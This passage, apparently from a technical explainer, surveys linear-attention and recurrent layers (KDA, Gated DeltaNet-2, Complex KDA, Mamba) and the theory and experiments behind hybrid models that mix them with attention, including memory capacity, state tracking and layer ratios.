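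Real keys spread over many channels, so a channel does not correspond to an item. In the earlier state (6.96, −2.72), halving only the second channel changes the value read with the key (0.6, 0.8) from 2 to about 3.09. Channel-wise decay can therefore distort an item instead of just weakening it, and the model has to learn keys for which the separate rates are useful. Channel-wise decay also makes the order of operations matter. KDA applies the decay before it reads the old value, so that it corrects the state that remains.

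Moonshot tested the separate rates on three synthetic tasks: reproducing a sequence in reverse, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and tracking a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. According to the codepointer blog post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and on the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Mamba-2 scored zero on all three by 1,024 tokens. These tasks require a layer to discard particular items at particular moments, so they favor KDA's design more than ordinary text does.

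### Keeping the numbers in range

Separate rates complicate training and prefill. In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the decay between two tokens is a single number, which the layer can apply after it has multiplied queries by keys. In KDA, each pair of tokens has a different amount of decay in every channel. If γ_t,c is the decay that has accumulated in channel c from the start of a chunk to token t, the match between the query of token t and the key of an earlier token i is

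$$\sum_{c} q_{t,c}\,\frac{\gamma_{t,c}}{\gamma_{i,c}}\,k_{i,c}$$

A GPU can compute this for all pairs as one matrix multiplication if it first multiplies each query by γ_t and divides each key by γ_i. The division can overflow because γ_i can become extremely small. If a channel retains a thousandth of its content at each token, γ after 16 tokens is 10⁻⁴⁸ and its reciprocal is 10⁴⁸. The largest number in BF16, the 16-bit format common in AI computing, is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The overflow occurs even though the ratio γ_t/γ_i in the formula never exceeds 1.

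When two tokens are in different blocks, the layer can avoid the problem by measuring both decays from a boundary between the tokens, which keeps both factors at or below 1. Within a block, no single boundary lies between every pair of tokens. Kimi Linear, Moonshot's first model with KDA, therefore handled the pairs inside each 16-token block individually, without the GPU's matrix-multiplication units. This step became the slowest part of the computation within a chunk.

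Moonshot removed it in Kimi K3, an open-weight hybrid released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 computes the logarithm of each decay as −5 times a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the log-decay stays between −5 and 0. Over 16 tokens its sum is at least −80, so the reciprocal of the cumulative decay stays below e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which fits in BF16. Every tile can therefore run as a dense matrix multiplication. Over 32 tokens, the reciprocal could reach e¹⁶⁰, which is too large for BF16.

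The bound does little to limit the layer's ability to erase information. Kimi Linear's decay had no lower limit, so a single token could erase a channel almost completely. In K3, a channel retains at least 0.67 percent of its content after one token, but two tokens in a row at that minimum leave less than 0.005 percent. In *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the model, Diogenes / Oratis credit the change with an order-of-magnitude improvement in hardware utilization. That is similar to the gap in peak speed between a GPU's matrix units and its other arithmetic units. The gain for a whole layer is probably smaller because the change affects only some of the tiles.

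FlashKDA, the software that Moonshot released for K3's prefill, uses chunks of 16 tokens, so a text of a million tokens needs 62,500 sequential updates. Codepointer describes how it divides the work between two programs. One prepares the matrices for all chunks in parallel, including the solution of the equations for the corrections. The other carries the state from chunk to chunk. For 16 tokens, the equations have an exact solution in a few small matrix multiplications:

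$$(I+T)^{-1}=(I-T)(I+T^2)(I+T^4)(I+T^8)$$

T contains the overlaps between keys, multiplied by decay and write strength. It has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so its sixteenth power is zero and the product is exact. Splitting the work in two made the software at least 15 percent faster overall than a single program. The update is still in use. Moonshot changed the attention layers in K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared in November 2026, but kept all 69 KDA layers, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

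### Separating erasing from writing

In all of these layers, β_t controls two things at once, how much of the old value the layer removes and how much of the new value it stores. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, give each its own gate:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,\big(I-(b_t\circ k_t)\,k_t^{\top}\big)+(w_t\circ v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The erase gate b_t has one number per channel of the key, and the write gate w_t has one per channel of the value. Suppose the layer writes 9 over a stored 5. With both gates at 1, reading with the key returns 9. If only the erase gate is 0, it returns 14, as in linear attention. If only the write gate is 0, it returns 0, because the layer has deleted the old value without storing a new one. If all entries of both gates equal β_t, the rule reduces to KDA.

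Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with recurrent states of equal size. The table shows those without attention layers. In the multi-key test, a model must retrieve one of several labeled items hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The last column averages six question-answering and extraction tasks on real documents of up to about 2,000 tokens.

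| Layer | Language tests | Multi-key retrieval | Retrieval from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 51.8% | 21.4% | 26.8% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 52.4% | 18.0% | 28.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 52.1% | 27.8% | 28.1% |
| KDA | 52.3% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 53.1% | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 without the correction | 52.6% | 30.9% | 29.1% |

The last row is the most direct test of the delta rule. It shows a version with the same number of parameters and the same kinds of gate that adds new values without first reading the old ones. Restoring the correction raises multi-key retrieval by 6.9 points. On a test with long, random values in about 2,000 tokens of text, it raises accuracy from 72.1 to 89.8 percent. Retrieval from real documents improves by only 0.8 points. Even without the correction, the layer does slightly better than KDA in all three columns, so the additional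 gates explain part of its lead. Most of their benefit comes from erasing. Multi-key retrieval fell to 30.6 percent when Hatamizadeh and colleagues reduced the erase gate to a single number per head, but only to 35.2 percent when they did the same to the write gate.

KDA's separate decay rates give it no consistent advantage over Gated DeltaNet in these experiments. Gated DeltaNet found a single item hidden in about 8,000 tokens, twice the training length, 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for KDA. Individual retrieval scores also vary oddly. On the test with random values, Gated DeltaNet improved from 54.2 to 60.6 percent when the text doubled to about 4,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet-2 fell from 89.8 to 31.8 percent.

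A larger comparison tested the layers in hybrid models that also had a few full-attention layers. Each model had 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7 percent across tests of knowledge, programming, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.3 for KDA and 60.1 for Mamba-2. Its lead was largest in mathematics, where it scored 2.7 points higher than KDA. The choice of recurrent layer therefore still mattered in models with attention. The comparison omitted the original Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet-2's extra gates slow training slightly.

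### Reflections and rotations

*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) keeps KDA's formula but widens its parameter ranges, allowing decay rates between −1 and 1 and β up to 2. A decay rate of −1 flips the sign of a channel. When β is 2, the layer subtracts twice what it reads, so the old value under the key changes sign instead of disappearing. Both operations are reflections, and two reflections in succession make a rotation.

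For example, suppose a layer has a state of (9, 0), decay rates of −1 and 1, a key of (0.707, 0.707), a β of 2 and a new value of zero. The decay changes the state to (−9, 0). The layer then reads −6.36 and subtracts twice that amount along the key, which gives (0, 9), a rotation by 90 degrees. Four such tokens return the state to (9, 0), so the layer can count tokens modulo four. Gated DeltaNet cannot rotate its state in one update, even with wider ranges for both its decay and β, because its single decay number cannot flip one component without flipping the rest. Mamba-3 also rotates its state, but it has no delta correction.

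Siems and colleagues tested this on tracking the order of shuffled objects. They trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 shuffles, tested them on longer ones and reported the best of three runs. With three or four objects, only the model with both extensions continued to work well beyond the training length, and its accuracy with four still declined on long sequences. With three objects, models with only one extension scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the same score a model would get by tracking only whether the number of swaps was odd or even. In the successful model, one head learned a β close to 2 and decay rates close to −1 and 1, as the theory predicts. The researchers also proved that a single layer can solve a harder task, tracking the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, but ordinary training did not find a solution.

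The benefit for language is much less clear. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Complex KDA averaged 54.06 percent on the same language tests, compared with 54.09 for ordinary KDA. In hybrids with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, Complex KDA had a slightly higher average, 54.4 percent compared with 53.9, but scored lower on all three retrieval tasks, by as much as 5.9 points. The trained language model made some use of rotations, mainly in its first two layers. The change reduces KDA's processing speed by only 3 to 4 percent.

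The result for ordinary KDA also makes Gated DeltaNet-2's advantage less certain. Siems and colleagues followed the training recipe of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, yet their KDA model scored 1.8 points higher than the earlier KDA model and 1 point higher than Gated DeltaNet-2. They suspect that their use of K3's bounded decay contributed to the difference. The gap between the two KDA models is more than twice the 0.8-point gap between the earlier KDA model and Gated DeltaNet-2, so the ranking of these layers at this size remains uncertain.

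## What a fixed-size memory loses and attention restores

A fixed-size state cannot keep everything in a long enough text, whatever its update rule. Attention keeps every token, but a fixed number of attention layers tracks step-by-step changes poorly, while some recurrent layers track them well. Several theorems from 2026 describe what hybrid models gain from combining both kinds of layer.

### How much a state can hold

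Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derived a limit by counting. Suppose a model reads a text and must then reproduce it from its state alone. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, while a vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L different texts of length L. If there are more texts than states, some texts leave the model in the same state, and it then gives the same answer for all of them. That answer can be right for only one. When the tokens are random, the chance of a perfect copy is therefore at most

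$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

This holds for every update rule, no matter how many parameters the model has or how much it computes per token.

One state of 128 by 128 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 262,144 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so the state can hold at most about 15,800 such tokens. With each additional token, the best possible chance of copying the whole sequence perfectly falls by a factor of 100,000.

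This is an upper limit and a poor guide to real performance. A head can store at most 128 items under keys that do not interfere with each other. Reaching the limit would require each stored value to encode about 123 tokens without error, and the rest of the model to pack and unpack them.

But a model has many states, and their capacities add up. The hybrid in the earlier worked example has 1,152, which raises the bound to about 18 million random tokens. Ordinary text is also partly predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token. The bound therefore hardly constrains a large model at today's context lengths. Recurrent models fail at lengths well below the bound because they don't learn to use their state fully.

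### Copying and looking things up

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded that length, while the best transformer remained nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. That transformer used a position encoding the researchers had designed with copying in mind. A transformer with rotary encoding, a common choice in language models, did much worse on long strings.

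Lack of room does not explain Mamba's difficulty, because a string of 300 random letters carries about 1,400 bits, less than 1 percent of what one 128 by 128 state can hold.

Transformers can use a simple method that needs only two layers. The first layer collects the last few tokens at each position. The second finds where those same tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them. The method fails only when a short sequence occurs more than once. The trained transformer apparently used something similar, because its accuracy started to drop when the researchers planted repeated sequences of five or more letters.

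Another pair of experiments shows more precisely where recurrent layers have trouble. The model received a random string and a short key from it, and had to output what came after the key in the string. When the key followed the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, it handled longer strings perfectly and beat some of the transformers, because with the key in its state it could ignore everything that didn't match. A recurrent layer can keep the right information if earlier input identifies what will be needed, but a question at the end of a long document may concern anything in it. This suggests putting the question before the document should help such a model.

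The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models and Pythia transformers a phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models generally predict text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. The largest Mamba model also scored zero at copying 300-token passages whose words were in random order. It did better on passages in their normal order, which are easier to compress.

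*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much recall matters for ordinary prediction. It trained 17 models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters to compare attention with gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance, much as S4 does, and multiply the result by a gate. To find the tokens that require recall, it looked for pairs of tokens that had already appeared in the same text but were rare in the training data. For example, if a text mentions Tim Rice, a later "Tim" makes "Rice" easy to predict, but only for a model that can retrieve the earlier mention.

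Tokens that completed such pairs made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap in prediction quality between gated convolutions and attention. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

This was surprising because gated convolutions had already passed synthetic recall tests. Those tests had one question per text and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Arora and colleagues designed a harder test, with many questions per text and 8,192 different tokens. A text might assign 4 to A, 3 to B and 6 to C, and the model would then have to give the values of A, C and B in turn. Two-layer attention models with vectors of width 64 solved the test at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when their vectors were at least as wide as the text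 was long.

Adding attention to just three layers removed the problem. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better, for models of about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Gated convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With three attention layers | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |
| With three, active only at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
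| With three, active at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |

Applying attention only at tokens that had already appeared closed most of the gap in recall, while applying the same layers at random positions did not help. The hybrid with full attention in three layers outperformed the transformer, mostly on tokens that did not require recall, so the convolutions helped in a way that attention did not.

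The 82 percent figure doesn't apply to current hybrids. Gated convolutions use weights fixed in advance, whereas Mamba and the delta-rule layers adjust what they store based on the text, which should make recall easier. In the previous section's comparison, recurrent layers of this kind still missed many of the items they had to retrieve.

### Why fixed depth makes shuffled cups hard

Some tasks need very little memory but many steps. Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups two at a time. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, moves the ball to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2. An observer has to remember only where the ball is, but must apply the swaps in order. This is called state tracking, and it is also needed to follow a program that reassigns variables or a text that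 lists the moves of a chess game.

A transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, and each layer adds one more step of computation. It could combine the swaps in pairwise rounds, as the parallel scan does with Mamba's updates. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so this method needs more layers for longer sequences. Some tasks have shortcuts. To compute parity, for example, a transformer can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. It would need a similar shortcut to track five cups with a fixed number of layers.

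The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if each gate can count how many of its inputs are on. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, such as cups, is among the hardest problems in NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in this class can be converted into it. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they are right, no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve the five-cup problem.

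Earlier work had placed transformers in TC⁰. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba are also in TC⁰, even though they process text one token at a time. Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a decay rate, and a product of ordinary numbers is the same in any order. A fixed-depth circuit can compute such a product all at once. The result of a series of swaps depends on their order, so the layer cannot represent swaps as decay rates. The argument applies to any layer that only rescales the entries of its state separately, including Mamba-2.

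The theorem assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers and that its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A model with 48 layers has more than enough depth to combine a million swaps in the 20 rounds required, provided it learns to do so.

In experiments, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90 percent accuracy on sequences of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, while an older type of recurrent network handled every length tested with one layer. These three models also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier task that TC⁰ contains, so part of the difficulty lies in learning rather than in what the layers can express.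 S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer on these two tasks, and often needed fewer.

How a text presents the changes also matters. The proof for chess assumes that each move lists only the starting and target squares. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier. More importantly, the limit applies to a single pass through the model. A reasoning model can write down the position of the ball after every swap, which turns one long computation into many short ones but uses extra tokens.

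### How a delta-rule layer swaps two items

The delta rule's correction can mix the entries of a state as well as rescale them. Suppose a state of (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) records which ball is under each of five cups. To swap cups 1 and 3, the layer uses the key (0.707, 0, −0.707, 0, 0) and a new value of zero. Reading the state with this key gives 0.707 × 1 − 0.707 × 3 = −1.414.

With a write strength β of 2, it subtracts twice this amount along the key, which swaps the two entries and gives (3, 2, 1, 4, 5). With β at 1, the maximum under the standard rule, the result is (2, 2, 2, 4, 5). Both entries are now the average of the two, so the layer has no record of which ball was where.

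An update multiplies the part of the state that lies along the key by 1 − β, which is an eigenvalue of the update matrix. This eigenvalue stays between 0 and 1 under the standard rule, but ranges from −1 to 1 if β can go up to 2. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that recurrent layers of this family cannot solve parity at every string length if all their eigenvalues are real and non-negative. On a long run of 1s, the state of such a layer settles toward a limit or keeps growing in one direction, but the correct answer flips with each new 1. The proof assumes finite-precision numbers, which all models use in practice.

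They then widened the range in both Mamba and DeltaNet without adding computation. The models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens and were tested on strings of 40 to 256. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and each figure is the best of three runs.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba, standard range | 0.00 | 0.10 |
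| Mamba, extended range | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, standard range | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, extended range | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The extended range helped Mamba less on arithmetic because Mamba can flip the sign of an entry but can't mix entries. With five objects and only swaps as inputs, one DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned the task fully. Arbitrary rearrangements were much harder, since one can take up to four swaps and a layer performs only one per token. Every model Grazzi and colleagues tested got whole sequences wrong before reaching 30 rearrangements. When they spread each rearrangement over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet handled about 50 rearrangements.

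According to the comparison by Siems and colleagues, four layers of Gated DeltaNet with the extended range are enough in theory for any number of objects. They also cite recent work on a gap between theory and practice. Linear recurrent layers have a limited ability to correct errors, so small inaccuracies in the state can build up over a long sequence.

Tracking is even harder when the moves are uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that a state of n − 1 numbers can track n objects if every move is certain. If some moves may not have happened, a state that stores a probability for each possible arrangement needs n! numbers. For five objects, that means 120 numbers instead of 4.

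For language, the benefit is modest. Grazzi and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and those with the extended range predicted text slightly worse overall, though the DeltaNet versions did better on code and mathematics. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Olmo Hybrid* that Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two of the best-known hybrids, do not use negative eigenvalues, so the proofs about swapping do not apply to them.

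### What a hybrid can compute that neither layer can

Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, combines attention with recurrent layers. Its developers proved that this combination can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. One such problem, which Merrill and colleagues call state-based recall, is to run a program that stores a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in that list, swaps the variables many times and then prints the bit at the position in the first variable. A transformer of fixed depth cannot follow an unlimited number of swaps, and a recurrent model cannot store a list of unlimited length.

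A hybrid can solve this task by switching layer types once, in either order. Gated DeltaNet layers can track the swaps, and attention can then look up the bit. Or attention can first fetch the five bits the variables point to, and Gated DeltaNet layers can then swap those bits.

The proof assumes β values up to 2 and an idealized attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores all others. The claim that transformers fail also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, while the claim about recurrent models follows from their limited capacity and needs no conjecture. Like most results of this kind, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

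Training did find them for small models. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid on short programs of this type. The hybrid remained essentially perfect up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the other two declined. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On simple lookup without swaps, the Gated DeltaNet model was only 68 percent accurate with 128 bits, which is again far too little information to fill its state. The training programs for the swapping tasks also included intermediate values of variables, which gave the models more guidance than ordinary code would.

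A second, more general theorem covers models that can append blank tokens to the text and use them as extra room for computation. Earlier work had shown that transformers with such padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids with the same padding can solve every problem in NC¹, such as evaluating a deeply nested formula of ANDs and ORs. The number of blanks can be any fixed power of the text's length. Even the square would mean a million blanks for a 1,000-token text, so the theorem describes what hybrids could do in principle more than how anyone would use them.

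The developers also argue that this added power makes training more efficient. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that language modeling consists of many separate subtasks, and an architecture that can express more of them can learn more from the same text. The developers prove this for an idealized model of training, but it is unclear whether ordinary text contains enough hard state tracking to make a difference. Olmo Hybrid needed less training data than a similar transformer, but after the main stage of training it was slightly worse at coding, where tracking variables should be most useful.

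### Getting by with less memory

The Olmo Hybrid theorems assume that attention can read the whole text. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) study the effect of limited memory, using tasks in which a small piece of information from far back determines what to do with a longer, more recent passage. In their version of selective copying, for example, the most recent number in the text specifies how many tokens to look back from the end.

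A purely recurrent model has to keep the entire passage in its state because any part might be needed later, so its state must grow in proportion to the passage. The proof of this assumes that the answers to a limited set of possible questions together determine the whole passage. In a transformer whose attention covers only a window of recent tokens, the windows of all the layers must add up to at least R if a change more than R tokens back can alter the answer. A hybrid avoids both requirements because its recurrent layers carry forward a number that its attention layers use to find the right token nearby.

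Full attention satisfies the condition by storing everything, so the result for transformers concerns the resources they need rather than what they can do. The result also concerns hybrids with short attention windows, whereas models such as Qwen3-Next use full attention in a few layers. In experiments on synthetic tasks that tested selective copying and recall with several keys, trained hybrids matched or beat pure models that had six times as many parameters. They also kept about 10 percentage points more accuracy than transformers on sequences longer than those in training.

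Other small experiments suggest that hybrids and purely recurrent models may differ partly in how reliably they train. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, added one attention layer to a recurrent model with a state of only 64 numbers, which cut its retrieval error rate from 99.4 percent to zero. The attention layer also added far more memory, so the two models were not evenly matched. On a task that combined retrieval with state tracking, the hybrid succeeded in every training run. But one run of a purely recurrent model also succeeded, so the task did not require a hybrid at that size.

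### Chains of lookups

Replacing attention layers can also remove some of a model's abilities. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) study a task in which each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. A two-step version might give a table of each department's manager, then a table of each employee's department, and then ask who manages a certain employee. The tables come in the reverse of the order in which they must be looked up, so a model reading the first one doesn't yet know which entry it will need.

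Earlier work had shown that L + 1 layers of full attention are enough for a chain of L lookups. Ye and colleagues prove that a hybrid with only L − 1 full-attention layers fails, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each of them. For two lookups, one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers is not enough. The proof covers Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and any other layer with a fixed-size state, and it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

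This is consistent with the Olmo Hybrid result. State-based recall takes many swaps but only one round of lookups, so a single attention layer can be enough. A chain of lookups needs a new round of attention for almost every step, and recurrent layers cannot replace it. For following such chains, the 12 attention layers of Qwen3-Next matter much more than its 36 recurrent ones, and a transformer with attention in all 48 layers could follow a longer chain in a single pass.

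But the theorem applies only to extremely long texts. It requires the product of the number of heads, their width and the bits per number to be at most n^(2^(−4L−2)), where n is the length of the text. For two lookups, the exponent is 1/1024. A layer with 32 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers has a product of 65,536, so the text would need about 10^4932 tokens for the theorem to apply. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and say that its practical implications need testing. They also note that even a one-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes out the intermediate results.

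MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had already reported in 2025 that its hybrid had trouble with multi-step reasoning. This fits the pattern, but the theorem cannot explain it at the lengths MiniMax used. In practice, whether a model with few attention layers has enough of them depends on how many it keeps and where they are in the stack.

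## How many attention layers to keep, and where

Developers choose the number of attention layers by experiment, because no theorem gives the number that a language model needs in practice. They also have to decide how to connect the attention and recurrent layers and, when they start from a trained transformer, which of its attention layers to keep.

### Three arrangements

Most hybrids alternate whole attention layers with whole recurrent layers. AI21 Labs' Jamba has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, and IBM's Granite 4.0 also alternates the two. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, say this arrangement is popular because it performs well and is simple to implement.

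Other hybrids run both mechanisms side by side in the same layer. NVIDIA's Hymba gives some of a layer's heads to attention and the rest to a state-space recurrence. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this halves the cache. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, pairs attention with Mamba-2 in every layer.

Phi-4-mini-flash, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, shares memory between layers. Its first half alternates Mamba with attention over a window of recent tokens, and ends with a single full-attention layer. The second half stores no keys and values of its own. Half of its token-mixing layers search the cache of that one full-attention layer. The others are gated memory units, which reuse the output m that the last Mamba layer produced for the current token:

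$$y=\big(m\circ\sigma(W_1x)\big)\,W_2$$

Here x is the token's vector in the later layer, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ is a smooth function that turns W₁x into gates. The unit lets a later layer select from what the Mamba layer has already read from its state, and the compute this takes does not depend on the length of the text. Because the second half adds nothing to the memory, it can skip every prompt token except the last during prefill.

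*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports that the reasoning version decodes up to ten times as fast as its predecessor, Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, when it writes 32,000 tokens after a 2,000-token prompt. One shared cache seems to be enough for retrieval, at least in small models. At one billion parameters, a simpler single-cache design averaged 37.2 percent on eight retrieval tests at 32,000 tokens, compared with 35.5 percent for a transformer.

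### One token through two hybrids

Suppose a document gives the amount of an invoice as 480 euros, and 10,000 tokens later the text reads "the amount due is". The model must now produce the amount. In an alternating hybrid, each layer adds the output of one function to the vector h of the token "is". Leaving aside the feed-forward networks, and in the notation of Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, this is

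$$h_{l+1}=h_l+f_l(h_l)$$

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid of this type, f is Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and attention in the fourth. The first three layers update their states with the token and add what they read from those states to the token's vector, which then reflects the recent wording as well as the token. The fourth layer computes a query from this vector, compares it with about 10,000 keys and may retrieve the amount. If the fourth layer does retrieve it, the fifth layer receives a vector that contains the amount and can write it into its state, where later tokens can read it without another search. The fourth layer also adds one key and one value per key-value head to its cache. The model has 24 layers, so each token goes through six searches, adds entries to six caches and updates the states of 18 layers.

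A parallel hybrid adds two outputs at once:

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+f_{\text{attention}}(h_l)+f_{\text{recurrent}}(h_l)$$

Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 layers that run attention and Mamba-2 in parallel. Both paths in a layer start from the same vector, so attention in the first layer cannot use that layer's Mamba-2 output, but attention in the second layer can. The model runs attention 36 times per token instead of six, but it also adds entries to 36 key-value caches. A parallel hybrid therefore saves memory only if its attention has fewer or narrower heads, or if most of its other layers are purely recurrent.

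### How recurrent layers supply word order

Attention by itself captures almost no information about token order. It computes a weighted average, which stays the same if two earlier tokens are swapped along with their keys and values. The mask provides some order information by preventing each token from attending to later ones, but most transformers also encode positions explicitly, usually by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position.

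The output of a recurrent layer depends on the order of its inputs. Suppose a Mamba-2 head with a decay of 0.9 stores 5 and then 3 under the same key, both at full strength. Reading that key then returns 7.5, but it would return 7.7 if the head had stored 3 first. A later attention layer computes its queries and keys from vectors that contain such differences, so it can tell the two orders apart without a position encoding. For this to work, at least one recurrent layer must come before the first attention layer.

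Dropping the position encoding can help with long texts, because a transformer has not learned to use positions beyond its training length. Bae and colleagues trained models on texts of about 8,000 tokens and hid a seven-digit number in longer ones. The transformer's accuracy fell almost to zero beyond the training length, while the hybrids still found the number at up to about 1.5 times that length. Earlier studies had found explicit position encoding redundant in hybrids, and Bae and colleagues suggest removing it to extend the range further. Phi-4-mini-flash has no explicit position encoding.

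### Recall decides the ratio

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They combined six types of recurrent layer with full attention, using 24, 12, 6 or 3 recurrent layers for each attention layer, and also trained ordinary transformers and models without attention.

The ratio of recurrent to attention layers had little effect on general language tests but a large effect on recall. At 1.3 billion parameters, most models averaged between 55 and 57 percent on the general tests. On RULER, a set of tests that includes retrieval and multi-step lookups, models without attention scored between about 10 and 35 percent, compared with about 42 percent for the transformer. Recall almost doubled as the ratio fell from 24:1 to 3:1, and at 3:1 most of the hybrids came close to the transformer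 or passed it. Wang and colleagues recommend ratios between 3:1 and 6:1, which reduce the cache by a factor of four to seven.

The study also found that the best recurrent layer on its own does not necessarily make the best hybrid. Among the smaller models, Gated DeltaNet had the highest language score without attention, 44.2 percent, but the best hybrid used HGRN-2, with six recurrent layers for each attention layer, and scored 45.6 percent. In HGRN-2, each channel has its own decay factor, and the key is one minus that factor, so a channel that forgets more also stores more of the new token. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2 hybrids tied at 56.5 percent. The differences are small, and each hybrid score is the layer's best result across several ratios, so these results are better evidence against relying on standalone rankings than for choosing HGRN-2.

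The choice of recurrent layer mattered more for recall. Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet or HGRN-2 beat the transformer by two to five percentage points at their best ratio of recurrent to attention layers. RetNet, whose decay rate is the same for every token, had almost no recall even with attention layers added. Wang and colleagues conclude that a hybrid needs a recurrent layer whose forgetting depends on the input, but they did not test that explanation by changing one component at a time.

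Bae and colleagues, most of them at Meta, varied the ratio in models of about a billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens. They adjusted the number of layers to keep the models about the same size. A lower loss means better prediction.

| Recurrent to attention | Mamba-2 layers | Attention layers | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0 | 16 | 2.750 | 52.0% |
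| 1:1 | 7 | 7 | 2.725 | 54.0% |
| 3:1 | 10 | 3 | 2.733 | 54.0% |
| 5:1 | 11 | 2 | 2.735 | 53.3% |
| 12:1 | 12 | 1 | 2.741 | 53.1% |
| Mamba-2 only | 13 | 0 | 2.758 | 52.3% |

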